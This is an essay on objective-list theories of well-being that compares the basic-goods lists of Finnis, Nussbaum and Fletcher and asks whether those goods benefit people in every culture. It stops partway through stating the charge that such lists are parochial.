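# Are the basic goods on philosophers' lists good for people in every culture?

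## Three lists of basic goods and four meanings of "universal"

Philosophers use "well-being" to mean whatever is good for a person in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes it as what makes a life valuable for the person living it. "In itself" excludes things that are merely useful, and Hooker's examples in *The Elements of Well-Being* are money, medicine and sleep. "For a person" excludes other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting is a kind of goodness, but it isn't good for the painting, and a gift to charity can be morally admirable whether or not it makes the giver's own life better. A basic good is something that benefits a person in itself, even if it is also useful. Calling friendship a basic good therefore means that it benefits people apart from any help their friends give them, which is a different claim from saying that friendly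 people are admirable.

There are three standard accounts of well-being, which Derek Parfit distinguished in 1984. Clark quotes his definitions in *Philosophical taxonomies of well-being* but argues that the division is a poor one. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that several things are good for a person in themselves, whether or not she wants or approves of them.

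Hooker gives an example that shows how these views differ. An amateur detective spends the last five years of her life investigating a child's disappearance and dies wrongly believing that she has solved it. A hedonist would say the mistake didn't make her life worse, because she never felt it. A desire theorist would say it did, because she wanted to solve the case and didn't. An objective list theorist who counts achievement or knowledge among the goods would agree that her life went worse, but because she lacked a real achievement and real knowledge, whatever she had wanted. The usual objection to the desire theory is that people can want odd things. Someone might want a saucer of mud, or want to count the blades of grass along a street, purely for its own sake, and Hooker thinks that getting it would do the person no good beyond any pleasure it brought.

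Clark finds four meanings of "objective" in use: that well-being is not up to the person, that it is not a mental state, that other people can know about it, and that other people may properly interfere with it. An objective list theorist needs to claim only that what is good for a person does not depend on that person's own attitudes, and that there are several such goods. Rice (2013) defines the view by these two claims in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*. They do not imply that other people may interfere. As Fletcher (2013) remarks in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, it may be good for you to have something without anyone else having permission to foist it on you.

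Suppose nobody in a community wants knowledge for its own sake. A desire theorist can conclude that knowledge in itself is not good for these people, and can accept that goods vary with what people want. An objective list theorist who includes knowledge has to say that they are missing something. Cultural difference is therefore much harder for her to accommodate than for the desire theorist. Hedonists face the same difficulty, though philosophers notice it less. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure for fear of corrupting his soul or angering his deity. If hedonism is true, any pleasure he feels despite his efforts is still good for him. Fletcher concludes that hedonism is a list theory with one item.

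### Which things, and why

Fletcher divides theories of well-being into two kinds, adapting a distinction from the philosopher Roger Crisp. *Enumerative* theories list the things that are good for us, and *explanatory* theories explain why those things are good for us. Fletcher compares this to wrongdoing, where the Ten Commandments list wrong acts and the divine command theory explains what makes an act wrong. The desire theory is explanatory. It holds that things benefit us because we want them, but leaves open which things we want. Hedonism and objective list theories are enumerative. Some philosophers offer both kinds of answer. Aristotle, for example, described the constituents of a good human life and tied them to the human function.

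The distinction matters for other cultures because philosophers who agree on every item of a list can disagree about why the items belong there. A perfectionist thinks knowledge is good for people because acquiring it perfects human nature, and so has a ready reason to expect the same goods wherever there are human beings. A philosopher who thinks nothing further explains why the items on the list are good has no such reason, and must argue separately that each one is good for people in every culture.

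Fletcher also separates two ways in which a good might depend on attitudes. A thing might benefit you only if you favour it, or you might be unable to have it at all without certain attitudes. Friendship consists partly of affection, so a person who feels affection for nobody has no friends. An objective list theorist can accept this and still hold that a friendship is good for someone who believes, perhaps on religious grounds, that she would do better without it.

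### The lists side by side

John Finnis, a legal philosopher in the natural law tradition of Thomas Aquinas, published a list of seven basic goods in 1980. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, lists ten "central human capabilities". A capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, whether or not one takes it. Fletcher proposes six goods. The table below groups the items by subject, but only roughly, because each philosopher divides them differently.

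| Subject | Finnis | Nussbaum | Fletcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life and health | Life | Life; Bodily Health; Bodily Integrity | – |
| Knowledge and thought | Knowledge | Senses, Imagination, and Thought | – |
| Beauty | Aesthetic experience | Part of Senses, Imagination, and Thought | – |
| Play | Play | Play | – |
| Friendship | Sociability (friendship) | Affiliation; Emotions | Friendship |
| Directing one's own life | Practical reasonableness | Practical Reason | – |
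| Religion | Religion | No separate item; a liberty under other headings | – |
| Feeling | – | Part of Senses, Imagination, and Thought | Happiness; Pleasure |
| Self-respect | – | Part of Affiliation | Self-respect |
| Achievement | – | – | Achievement |
| Virtue | – | – | Virtue |
| Animals and nature | – | Other Species | – |
| Political and material standing | – | Control over One's Environment | – |

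Some form of friendship is the only good that all three lists plainly share. Finnis and Nussbaum also both cover life, thought, beauty, play and the direction of one's own life. Nussbaum and Fletcher both cover pleasure and self-respect. Finnis treats pleasure as one aspect of taking part in the other goods, so he does not list it separately. He also leaves out virtue, because he regards courage, generosity and the like as ways of pursuing the basic goods rather than as further goods.

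The lists differ most strikingly on knowledge. Finnis discusses it first and gives it its own chapter, while Fletcher leaves it out. Fletcher suggests that listing knowledge separately would be double-counting, because when knowledge seems to benefit someone, the benefit may really come from achieving an intellectual goal or exercising an intellectual virtue, and his list already includes achievement and virtue. Hooker's treatment of knowledge contains a fair reply, which is that people sometimes come to know important things they never set out to learn, and such knowledge is not an achievement. Hooker therefore keeps knowledge on his list, along with pleasure, friendship, significant achievement and autonomy, but drops appreciating beauty and living a morally good life.

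Knowledge would fit poorly with Fletcher's six goods for another reason. Each of them includes some favourable attitude on the person's part (a desire, an affection, an endorsement), and he regards this as a chief attraction of the theory. But a person can know something, or be alive and healthy, without caring about it at all. If Fletcher added knowledge, life or health to his list, he could no longer claim that every good on it includes such an attitude.

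Some blanks in Fletcher's column mark goods that he says he has not tested, namely autonomy, aesthetic appreciation, love and freedom. He leaves open whether some of them belong on his list. The other lists are not fixed either. Nussbaum calls hers open-ended and has changed it over the years. A later version of Finnis's list, which he developed with Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, adds skilled work and marriage, according to the *Introduction to New Natural Law Theory* from Natural Law, Natural Rights, and American Constitutionalism. If marriage is a basic good in its own right, rather than a local form of friendship, then a society without marriage lacks something that no amount of friendship can supply. A local form is the particular practice through which a culture realises a general good.

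The philosophers who disagree here read the same journals and the same works of Aristotle. Cultural differences can hardly explain why Fletcher and Hooker differ over knowledge. So when people elsewhere also differ over it, we should not assume that their culture is the reason.

The lists also differ in how detailed their items are. Finnis's sociability ranges from a minimum of peace among neighbours to full friendship, and a society with none of this would be surprising. Nussbaum's Affiliation includes concern for others and social interaction, but it also entails protection against discrimination on grounds of race, sex, sexual orientation, ethnicity, caste, religion and national origin. Many societies have rejected some of these protections. The more an item includes, the easier it is to find a culture that does not accept it. The table lists both items in the same row, for friendship,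 although they differ greatly in how much they include.

### What each list is for

Finnis's goods are reasons for action. *The Good of Play in John Finnis's Natural Law and Natural Rights* (2020) describes them as the starting points of all practical deliberation, because they make options worth considering. Morality comes in only afterwards, as the requirement to choose reasonably among those options. On this view, knowledge is worth having before anyone asks whether it would be right to seek it on a given occasion.

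Fletcher offers only a theory of well-being, and by his own account only half of one, since he covers what makes a life go well but not what makes it go badly. He does impose one condition relevant to other cultures. He thinks it implausible that a person's life could go well simply because she serves a certain social role, does a particular kind of work, or lives in a particular kind of community, if she is indifferent to these things or loathes them. A tradition that puts faithfully performing one's role at the centre of a good life would have to meet this condition or reject it.

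Nussbaum's ten capabilities are entitlements that a society must secure for every citizen, up to some threshold, to count as fully just. She calls the list a partial moral conception, introduced for political purposes only, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* notes that she does not intend to provide a comprehensive doctrine of human flourishing. Clark nonetheless names her, with Aristotle, as an example of an objective list theorist. The label fits if it means only that she thinks certain things matter for everyone, whatever they prefer, and not that her ten items are meant to be everything that makes a life good.

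Capabilities also require different evidence. The distinction between a capability and what people do with it comes from the economist Amartya Sen. He compares a person who goes hungry because she cannot get food with one who is fasting. Their bodies may be in much the same condition, but the one who fasts had the opportunity to eat. In Ethos' *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes a capability as internal formation combined with external possibility, so neither a law that exists only on paper nor a talent that a person has no chance to use is enough.

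Nussbaum thinks a community whose members never vote and think voting wrong, such as the Amish in the United States, is no objection to her list, because an Amish citizen can believe that political participation is wrong and still endorse everyone's right to vote. Similarly, she says a woman who believes in the seclusion of women might support the listed opportunities for all women and use few of them herself. Evidence about how people live, or about what they want for themselves, therefore does not settle much about Nussbaum's list. Evidence that people object to others having these opportunities would be more informative.

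Autonomy illustrates the difference. Hooker holds that autonomy makes a life better for the person who lives it, so a culture that sees no value in it at least raises a question for his view. Nussbaum declines to endorse autonomy as a general good, out of respect for people who prefer to live under religious authority, provided that they have certain basic opportunities and can leave. An ethnographic report of such a culture could therefore challenge Hooker's view more than Nussbaum's. It might still challenge hers, since one of her ten items is being able to reflect critically on the planning of one's life, and some people may not want their neighbours or their children to have that ability.

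### Four claims that go by one name

When someone says that a basic good is universal, she may mean any of the following.

- *Universal recognition*: people in every culture regard the item as good.
- *Universal benefit*: the item is good for every person, whether or not that person's culture regards it as good.
- *Same weight everywhere*: the item counts for as much against the other goods, when they conflict, in one culture as in another.
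- *Same local form everywhere*: every culture realises the item through the same practices.

These are independent of one another, and friendship is enough to show it. The cases that follow are invented.

A good can have universal recognition without universal benefit, or the reverse, because recognition is a claim about cultures and benefit is a claim about each person. Suppose every culture praises friendship, but some people are natural solitaries whose lives would be no better for having a friend. Friendship is then universally recognized but does not benefit everyone, even if every culture is right about its members in general. Now suppose friendship benefits everyone, but one sect teaches its members to avoid particular attachments because they distract the soul from God. Friendship is then universally beneficial but not universally recognized, and the sect's members lose something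 good, though none of them thinks so.

Two cultures can share a local form of friendship but give friendship different weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, making a different point, describes a choice about whether to take a highly paid job many miles from one's friends and family. Suppose nearly everyone in one culture takes the job and nearly everyone in another stays. People in both may regard friendship as good, it may really be good for them, and they may conduct their friendships in the same way. Cultures can also give friendship the same weight but differ in its local form. Two peoples might make equal sacrifices for their friends, while one seals friendship with a ritual that turns friends into kin, with fixed duties towards each other's children, and the other leaves friendship wholly informal.

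"Same weight" is also ambiguous. It can mean the weight people give to a good or the weight the good has in making their lives better. A survey of priorities can measure the first, but it doesn't show whether those priorities are right, just as people's recognition of a good doesn't show that it benefits them.

None of the three philosophers claims that the basic goods have the same weight in every culture. Finnis denies that his seven goods have any objective ranking, and expects each person to set priorities that suit her temperament, upbringing, capacities and opportunities. Fletcher makes no claim about relative importance. Nussbaum comes closest to a fixed rule, since she holds that a society does its citizens an injustice if it neglects one capability to promote the others. But her rule covers only a minimum, and does not determine how people should rank the goods in their own lives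 above it.

These philosophers also don't claim that the goods take the same form in every culture. Finnis thinks people satisfy their curiosity through mathematics, but also through detective stories and gossip. Nussbaum deliberately words her items abstractly so that each nation can specify them to fit its own history, and she suggests that a rule on free speech that suits Germany might be too restrictive in the United States. So a critic who points out that the Japanese and the Brazilians have different ideas of how to treat a friend has not yet contradicted these philosophers.

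Finnis, Fletcher and Nussbaum all need some version of universal benefit. Finnis and Fletcher claim that the things they list are good for people as such. Nussbaum claims that everyone is justly entitled to the opportunities on her list.

### Why opinion does not settle benefit

On an objective list theory, a good can benefit people whether or not they approve of it. If some culture does not value knowledge, that alone doesn't show that knowledge isn't good for everyone. People may be wrong about what is good for them, as Clark's grandmother was when she believed that smoking was good for her asthma.

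One reason people can be mistaken about basic goods is that they don't know the alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an orphan raised in a monastery from infancy, who can stay as a monk or work outside as a cook or a gardener. He stays because he has no conception of any other life, so his choice is poor evidence that the monastery is best for him. Another reason is that people adjust their preferences to what their circumstances allow, which Sen and Nussbaum call adaptive preference. A woman who has never had any prospect of schooling may stop wanting it, and Nussbaum thinks it would be a bad error to conclude that schooling would do nothing for her. She adds that moral claims can be justified long before they are widely accepted, citing those of Gandhi, Martin Luther King and the early feminists.

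Agreement is not proof either, because everyone might share a mistake or value a thing for the wrong sort of reason. Suppose that people in all societies prize their friends, and when asked why, they mention help with the harvest and loans in bad years. That would show that friendship is useful everywhere, but not that it is good in itself, as a basic good must be.

Still, people's opinions about what is good in itself are relevant. Doctors can establish that smoking harms the lungs without asking anyone's opinion, but nobody has an instrument for detecting basic goods. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the only way to decide what goes on a list is reflective judgement, or intuition, and this holds for rival theories of well-being too. People in every culture make reflective judgements. If a philosopher's considered view that knowledge is good in itself is evidence that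 it is, then someone else's considered view that it isn't is also evidence, unless there is a particular reason to discount it.

Sometimes there is such a reason. The orphan monk has never seen a garden from the inside, and the woman without schooling has had cause to lower her hopes. But when people still disagree after thinking the matter over, and they are well informed and have real options, an appeal to ignorance or adaptation begins to look like a way to protect the list from any evidence. Much therefore depends on who disagrees, about which item, and what they would say if they knew more.

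The parochialism charge is that a list offered as universal encodes the ideals of its authors' culture or class. Critics say that if the lists rest on what seems evident to their authors on reflection, they may record only what seems evident to educated people in the West.

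## How the authors argue that their lists hold for everyone

How damaging that charge is depends on how well the authors can defend their lists. Finnis (2011), in *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, argues that people with the right experience can simply see that the basic goods are good. Nussbaum first argued from problems that every human being faces, and later from an agreement that people of different religions might reach. Fletcher compares imagined lives and judges which is better. None of the three defends a list by counting the cultures that accept it.

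### Seeing that something is good

Finnis works out his argument for knowledge before turning to the other goods, and he starts from ordinary curiosity. Someone wants to know a particular thing, finds it out, and is glad to know it. She learns that questions have answers, that answers raise further questions, and that other people could ask them too. She may then come to think that finding things out is good in general and for anyone. On page 65 he says that the goodness of knowledge is self-evident, meaning that nobody can demonstrate it and nobody needs to.

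He thinks we know that knowledge is good in the same way that we know the principles by which scientists judge evidence, such as the principle that we should prefer theories that are simple, predict well and explain a lot. Nobody can prove such principles without relying on them, yet on page 69 he says they are obvious to anyone with experience of inquiry. He is not claiming that everyone accepts that knowledge is good. A newborn baby, for example, has never asked a question, so she cannot see that answers are worth having. He is also not claiming that we can trust whatever we feel certain of.

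Finnis argues for the other goods much more briefly. By page 86 he is no longer offering proofs, and he says the proper way to proceed is to name something as good in itself and add "don't you think?" His paragraph on friendship, two pages later, ends with such a question.

Finnis does not appeal to facts about human nature, as many people would want to, because he denies that anyone can infer a value from facts (p. 66). Even if every human being wanted knowledge and thought it valuable, it would not follow that knowledge is valuable. People also have strong inclinations towards things that do them no good, so a list of human urges, however common, would not be a list of goods. In his 2011 postscript, Finnis mentions Aristotle's example of people who crave coal, and adds the urge to gratuitous cruelty.

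Finnis still finds anthropology useful as a source of what he calls "reminders" (pp. 81, 84). Someone with little curiosity of her own may learn from the life of Socrates or Galileo how much a person can make of curiosity. Similarly, someone who reads about the games of a distant people may see the point of something she had never thought of doing, though she must then judge for herself whether it is worth doing. Finnis believes that every human society shows a concern for most of his seven goods, but he doesn't offer this as proof that they are good.

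Finnis is right that the inference would be invalid as a deduction. But agreement can still be evidence, as it is when several witnesses give the same account of an accident. He comes close to allowing this on page 433, where he says that other people's views about what is good implicitly challenge one's own, which are open to correction. It would be odd if other people's disagreement could count against a judgment but their agreement could never support it.

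### When different things seem evident

The obvious objection to self-evidence is that it can't settle disputes about which goods are basic. Finnis, after careful thought, sees an independent good in play and doesn't list honour. A woman who has thought about it carefully too might find it evident that honour is good in itself, and see nothing in play except rest and pleasure. Each can say "don't you think?" to the other, but appealing to self-evidence won't show which of them is right.

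Finnis replies, in part, that a good is evident only to people who attend carefully and honestly to what it offers and have enough experience to understand it. This fairly explains some disagreements, especially when we can establish separately that someone lacks the experience. A child who has had to work since she was five, for example, may not know what play is like. But the woman who values honour can likewise suggest that Finnis has never lived among people for whom honour mattered, so the explanation does not favour either side.

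On page 73 Finnis also says that bringing up other people's opinions changes the subject, because the question was whether a thing is good, not who thinks so. That is a good reply to a sceptic who merely points out that opinions vary, but a poor one to this woman, who is herself making the same kind of judgment as Finnis about the same question and has reached a different answer.

Finnis has a further argument that applies only to knowledge. Some statements, such as "I do not exist", are false whenever anyone makes them. He argues on pages 74 and 75 that "knowledge is not a good" is similar. Anyone who seriously asserts it implies that it is worth asserting because it is true, and therefore that truth is worth knowing, which contradicts the assertion. He presents this argument as limited and defensive, since it shows at most that nobody can coherently argue against the value of knowledge.

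The argument may not show even that. A mother might tell her son that knowledge is not worth pursuing for its own sake, hoping to save him ten wasted years at university. She believes this truth is worth telling, but as a means to something else, which is consistent with what she says. And a community with no interest in knowledge for its own sake need not assert anything about it.

The comparison with scientific principles is also less convincing for the other goods. A scientist who ignores the principles of evidence will probably fail in her aim of finding out the truth, but a person who sees no good in play need not fail in any of her aims.

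In the original text of 1980, on pages 86 and 87, Finnis considered whether having children is a separate basic good. He decided that it isn't, and divided the goods of family life between life, friendship and knowledge. In the postscript he says that this discussion missed a basic good, marriage, which Aquinas and the social anthropologists had identified long before. His theory allows for this, since someone can miss a self-evident good by not attending to it properly. But he could have missed honour in the same way, so his not seeing that it is a basic good is weak evidence that it isn't one.

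Many people see no good in religion, but Finnis makes it easier to accept as a basic good by describing it very broadly. On page 89 he asks whether it isn't at least important to have thought reasonably about where the order of the universe and human freedom come from, even if one's answer is agnostic or negative. An atheist can readily agree that it is. But she seems to have accepted the value of a kind of knowledge, and it isn't clear that she has accepted religion as a further good. An item described so broadly that nobody objects to it may no longer be distinct from the others on the list.

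### Problems that nobody can avoid

Nussbaum's early argument clarifies what people who disagree in this way are disagreeing about. In *Non-Relative Virtues*, Nussbaum (1987) replies to philosophers who see that different societies admire different character traits and suspect that any list of virtues merely reflects local tradition. Virtues are dispositions to act well, so they are different from basic goods. But Katzer (2010) explains in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum’s Political Philosophy* that Nussbaum later based her list of capabilities on much the same areas of human experience as her account of the virtues.

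Nussbaum takes her method from Aristotle. He starts with areas of life, which she calls *spheres of experience*, in which more or less every human being has to choose and act somehow. All of us face death, have bodily appetites, must divide up limited resources, and have some attitude to our own worth. The *thin* definition of a virtue is whatever disposes a person to choose and respond well in one of these spheres. The *thick* definition specifies what choosing well there consists in. Courage, thinly defined, is whatever disposes a person to respond well to serious danger, above all the danger of death. According to Nussbaum, the early Greeks thought this meant waving swords around, and by Aristotle's time they had a more inward and civic idea of it. They had changed their thick definition of courage but were still talking about the same virtue.

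Aristotle treats words for natural things in the same way. People heard a noise in the clouds and called it thunder before they knew what it was. Those who said Zeus was making the noise were wrong about thunder, and they could be wrong only because they were talking about the same noise as everyone else. Nussbaum thinks the same is true of courage and justice. If two societies have different ideas of justice, they are giving rival answers to the same question, and at least one may be mistaken.

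Her most difficult example is a virtue Aristotle calls greatness of soul, which belongs to a man who rightly thinks himself worthy of great things. Relativists like to cite it because it sounds so much like a certain kind of Greek gentleman. A Christian who believes that we ought to recognize our own weakness and sinfulness will not regard it as a virtue, and will instead admire humility, which Aristotle does not include. We might conclude that the Greeks and the Christians had different lists of virtues that cannot be compared.

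Nussbaum points out that greatness of soul and humility both concern a person's attitude to his own worth. Everyone has some such attitude, and it can be good or bad. We can therefore define a virtue thinly as whatever it is to think and act well with regard to one's own worth. Greatness of soul is the Greek thick definition of this virtue, and humility is the Christian one. She admits that Aristotle should have given the virtue a neutral name, since asking what true greatness of soul consists in already rules out the Christian's answer. Even so, she says, later writers used Aristotle's term to continue the same debate. The Stoics connected greatness of soul with the idea that only virtue matters and external things are worthless, and Christian writers then connected it with their own low opinion of the body and earthly life.

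However, Greeks and Christians agree only that there is a right way to regard oneself, which hardly anyone would deny. They disagree about what it is. Thin definitions are universal because they leave out everything that people disagree about, but a list of basic goods needs to say more than that. Fletcher, for example, lists self-respect. If self-respect only means having the right attitude to one's own worth, a monk who sincerely thinks himself the worst of sinners will say that he has it. If it means thinking fairly well of oneself, Fletcher has sided with a view closer to Aristotle's than to the monk's.

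There is another gap between these shared problems and a list of goods. Nussbaum's argument identifies subjects on which all human beings must take some position, but we need a further argument to show that any particular thing is good for them. Everyone has to face death, for example, but death is not on anyone's list. We all begin life as helpless babies who depend on others, which shows that we need other people but not yet that friendship is good in itself.

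### One question, several answers

Nussbaum spends the second half of her paper on objections. She concedes that virtue differs from thunder. Everyone hears the thunder they are trying to explain, but with virtue, people share only the circumstances they have to respond to, such as danger or scarcity, and there might be several good ways to respond.

She accepts this, and expects that critical discussion will leave us with a few acceptable accounts of some virtues. She thinks eliminating the bad ones would still be a considerable success. Her example is a law in the Greek city of Cyme, under which a court had to convict a man of murder if the accuser could produce enough of his own relatives as witnesses. Aristotle thought this law was stupid, and it is hard to disagree. She adds that ruling out accounts of human worth that depend on original sin would be enormously significant. But that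 is much harder than rejecting the law in Cyme, because it requires arguing with Christians about whether human beings are sinful by nature, a question philosophers and theologians have not settled.

There may be one correct general account of a good that people can put into practice in many ways. For example, friends in England and friends in ancient Athens had different customs about visiting each other. Nussbaum says that both sets of customs can fit the same account of friendship, on which friends benefit each other and wish each other well, enjoy each other's company, are aware of this, share a conception of the good, and in some sense live together. So if people in some society visit their friends only on feast days, that doesn't show that the society lacks friendship.

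This defence is legitimate, but an author can use it too freely. If any relationship could count as a local form of friendship, no evidence could count against the claim that friendship is universal. Nussbaum's account avoids this problem because it excludes some relationships. Suppose a landlord and his tenants exchange gifts every year only because each side fears the other. On her account they are not friends, whatever they call each other, because they do not wish each other well. The defence is most convincing when the author has said what friendship requires before she looks at the customs.

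Nussbaum thinks the most serious threat to her argument is that culture shapes the experiences themselves, not only people's opinions about them. She takes one example from the Epicureans, who noticed that people learn to think they need expensive fish and meat, and after a time really do feel hungry for them. She takes another from the historian Michel Foucault, who argues that the Greeks treated sexual desire much as they treated hunger and thirst, as an appetite to master, and thought it mattered little morally whether a man's partner was male or female. If this is right, it is naive to suppose they were having our debate about homosexuality. There may therefore be no shared experiences for the thin definitions to pick out.

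Nussbaum concedes that nobody sees the world without interpreting it, but she denies that this makes people's experiences too different to compare. Greek ideas of death and womanhood are strange to us, yet Sophocles' *Antigone* moves us and we understand the choices its characters face. She lists eight features of human life that overlap enough across cultures for people to discuss them together: mortality, the body, pleasure and pain, cognitive capability, practical reason, early infancy, affiliation and humour.

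Her evidence is best for the body, because people everywhere need much the same nutrition, whatever they have learned to feel hungry for. For humour she offers little more than an assertion, which she admits is somewhat bold. She also says that when people from different parts of the world discuss hunger or justice, they find that they are discussing the same problem. That is probably true of the people who come to such discussions, but they are likely to believe already that there is a common problem, so they may not be a good sample of their cultures.

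Nussbaum connects another objection with Karl Marx, that some of these experiences are avoidable. Aristotle said that a society which abolished private property would also abolish generosity, because people would have nothing of their own to give. A Marxist might reply that we should then stop regarding generosity as a permanent human virtue. Nussbaum answers that some features of human life, such as death and our need for food and help, are so central that creatures without them would have a different kind of good from ours. She leaves open whether property is one of these features. So by her own early argument, the ability to hold property has a weaker claim to being universal than bodily health, although both are on her later list of capabilities.

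### Agreement for different reasons

In her later work, Nussbaum wants a list that both the Greeks and the Christians could accept as a basis for politics while still disagreeing about other things, so she no longer needs to show that either were right about human worth. She takes the idea of such agreement from the political philosopher John Rawls, who called it an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same list for different religious or philosophical reasons.

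A Catholic, a Buddhist and an atheist could all agree that everyone should have a real opportunity to be educated. The Catholic might support it because God gave people minds to use, the Buddhist because ignorance is a cause of suffering, and the atheist because she thinks this life is the only one we have and education makes it richer. None of them has to accept the others' reasons. Agreement is also easier because the items on the list are general, and because they are opportunities that nobody has to take up.

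Katzer describes two methods that Nussbaum used alongside this one, and finds problems with both. One was to study myths and stories from many cultures to see how human beings understand themselves. But the stories conflict. Livy tells a Roman fable in which society is like a body and each class has its proper place, and Nietzsche thought that the best kind of person would be master over others. If we keep only the texts that favour equality, we have chosen our evidence to suit the conclusion. The other method was to ask what a life must include for us to recognize it as human. This may work for the capacity to make reasoned choices, but not for political participation, since a slave in ancient Rome had no say in politics and nobody doubts that he was human.

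Katzer's objections to overlapping consensus are more important, because Nussbaum relies on it most in her later books. Rawls was describing a society that already had democratic institutions, so he could start from the ideas implicit in them. The world as a whole has no such institutions. More than 160 states have ratified the international covenant on civil and political rights, but Katzer suspects that many are only paying lip service to it. Nussbaum acknowledges that universal acceptance of liberal institutions is a hope for the future. The consensus is therefore mostly hypothetical, a prediction of what people would agree to if they met on the right terms.

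The right terms require people to reflect critically on their traditions and to be free from "intimidation and hierarchy". These conditions seem reasonable, since a woman's agreement shouldn't count if her husband is intimidating her. Katzer thinks they are not enough to produce agreement on a liberal list, because some people reject liberal ideas even in free academic discussion. He mentions the legal scholar Makau Mutua, who argues that a group may restrict its members' freedom of religion for the sake of its way of life.

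Nussbaum also asks people to start from the idea of human dignity and consider which opportunities a life worthy of it requires. Katzer points out that dignity in its modern sense already includes the moral equality of all human beings. Anyone who starts there will quite easily arrive at equal political rights and protection against discrimination. But someone who believes that God or nature has given people different ranks would not accept that starting point.

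He argues that those rights may be on the list because justice requires them, not because each person needs them to live well. He doesn't conclude that anything is wrong with the rights, and neither should we. His point isn't a serious problem for Nussbaum, since she is listing entitlements, but it means that the expected consensus on these items isn't independent evidence that they benefit everyone. The argument is more informative about items such as bodily health, which people who reject equality can also accept as good, at least for themselves.

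### Comparing two lives

Fletcher tests whether something belongs on the list by comparing two imagined people who have exactly the same goods, except that one has more of the thing in question. If that person seems better off, this is some evidence that the thing is a basic good, and if the two seem equally well off, this is some evidence that it isn't. The test doesn't require a theory of human nature or an international discussion.

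The test might go like this for friendship. Ruth and Ines are retired teachers who each taught hundreds of children to read, which is a real achievement. They are equally virtuous, equally happy, and have the same degree of self-respect. They also get the same amount of pleasure from life, but some of Ruth's comes from a weekly walk with a friend of forty years, while Ines gets that much more from better dinners. Ines has neighbours whose company she likes, but she has no friends. Is Ruth's life better for her than Ines's life is for Ines?

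Most of us will be inclined to say that Ruth is better off, but we should check what is influencing us. Fletcher warns that a thing's usefulness can distract us. If we are imagining Ines ill in bed with nobody to bring her soup, we are thinking about what friends are useful for, so we should add that neither woman will ever need this kind of help. We should also remember that Ines is as happy as Ruth and just as virtuous, so our answer shouldn't depend on imagining her lonely and miserable or on admiring Ruth's loyalty. If we still think that Ruth is better off, we have reason to keep friendship on the list. Some people will be less confident than they were at the beginning.

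We can use the same procedure to check whether the list is missing something. To test honour, we would imagine two lives with equal amounts of all six of Fletcher's goods, add honour to one, and see whether that life seems better. Fletcher counts any such result as evidence, but says that further argument could outweigh it. For example, the apparent value of honour might really be the value of self-respect, just as he suspects that the apparent value of knowledge is really the value of achievement or virtue.

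### Goods that leave nobody cold

Fletcher also wants his list to meet a condition that he takes from the philosopher Peter Railton. Railton thought that something can't be good for a person if it wouldn't appeal to her at all. A theory that allowed this would be "intolerably alienated" from the person whose good it is meant to describe. We might especially worry about this when someone from one culture tells a person in another that her life is going well or badly.

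The desire theory avoids this alienation, but it counts the saucer of mud as good for anyone who wants it. Fletcher thinks he can avoid both problems, because each of his goods includes a favourable attitude. This is clear enough for friendship. He argues that it is also true of achievement, because you can't achieve something without having aimed at it, and to aim at something is to want it, or at least to be in a state very like wanting it. So nobody could have plenty of the goods on his list and be indifferent to everything in her life. But on his view, wanting something isn't what makes it good, so a saucer of mud isn't good for someone just because she wants it.

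Reichlin (2025) points out a gap in this answer in *The Desirability of the Good*. A friend wants her friend to be happy, but that doesn't mean she wants to have a friend. She may have drifted into the friendship without wishing for one. Or imagine a nun who has grown fond of another nun and regrets it because she believes she should love everyone equally. The friendship engages her feelings, but if we tell her that it makes her life better, she will not recognize this as a description of her own good. Fletcher has shown that his goods always involve some of a person's attitudes, but these may not be the attitudes that matter most to her.

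Reichlin prefers to say that a thing is good for people if it is *desirable*, and he gives five conditions: most people want it most of the time; most people who get it welcome it, even if they had not wanted it before; the satisfaction lasts; people who have it without noticing can come to appreciate it; and people who lose it miss it deeply. He thinks that friendship, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health all meet these conditions. In his view, a person who doesn't want one of these things will probably come to want it once she has experienced it, and so will not feel alienated for long.

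Unlike Finnis, Reichlin treats what people want as evidence of what is good, although he agrees that wanting a thing does not make it good. His conditions are mostly claims about what most people want, enjoy and miss, so evidence from other cultures could support or refute them. He relies largely on common experience, and the research he cites in support concerns old age. He cannot know from the common experience of people around him, for instance, whether most people in every culture would miss autonomy.

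Reichlin treats autonomy more cautiously than the other goods. He says it may be less valuable for people who, for cultural or individual reasons, lack confidence in making decisions, and that they may need support from others in learning to appreciate it. But this assumes that a person who cares little about deciding for herself must lack confidence. She may instead think that her family makes better decisions together than she would make alone.

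### Whose judgments?

Fletcher says that in his test "we" should imagine the two lives and see what we find plausible, but he doesn't say who "we" are. In practice, the people who carry out the test are mostly philosophers and their readers. Reichlin observes that such comparisons depend on intuition and don't help people who don't trust it. A more specific difficulty for claims about all cultures is that people who do trust their intuitions might have different ones. The nun could carry out the test properly and conclude that Ines is better off than Ruth.

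Fletcher has a general answer to the complaint that his list is arbitrary, which is that every explanation stops somewhere. A hedonist can't say why pleasure is good any more than Fletcher can say why friendship is. This is a good answer to a hedonist who claims to have a less arbitrary theory, but it doesn't answer the nun, who accepts that explanations have to stop and thinks Fletcher has stopped in the wrong place.

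Putting the test to more people would help. Anyone who can follow a story about two retired teachers can say which of them is better off. Their answers would be more useful than answers to the question of whether friendship is important, because people may call friendship important only because friends are useful, and the story rules out that reason. But not everyone will accept the story. Fletcher has to assume that we can take friendship out of a life and leave everything else unchanged. In a community where people think that a person without friends has failed in her duties and should be ashamed, they may say that Ines can't be as virtuous as Ruth or have as much self-respect. They would then be denying that the two lives differ only in friendship, not that friendship is a basic good, so their answers wouldn't show whether they think it is one.

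## The charge that the lists are Western or elitist, and the replies

Finnis, Nussbaum and Fletcher have all spent their careers in English-speaking universities and learned philosophy from many of the same books. We can state the charge that their lists are parochial as an argument.

1. The authors of the list share a culture and a class.
2. Authors from another culture or class would have written a different list.
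3. Nothing supports this list apart from its authors' own judgments.
4. So the claim that the list holds for everyone is unsupported.

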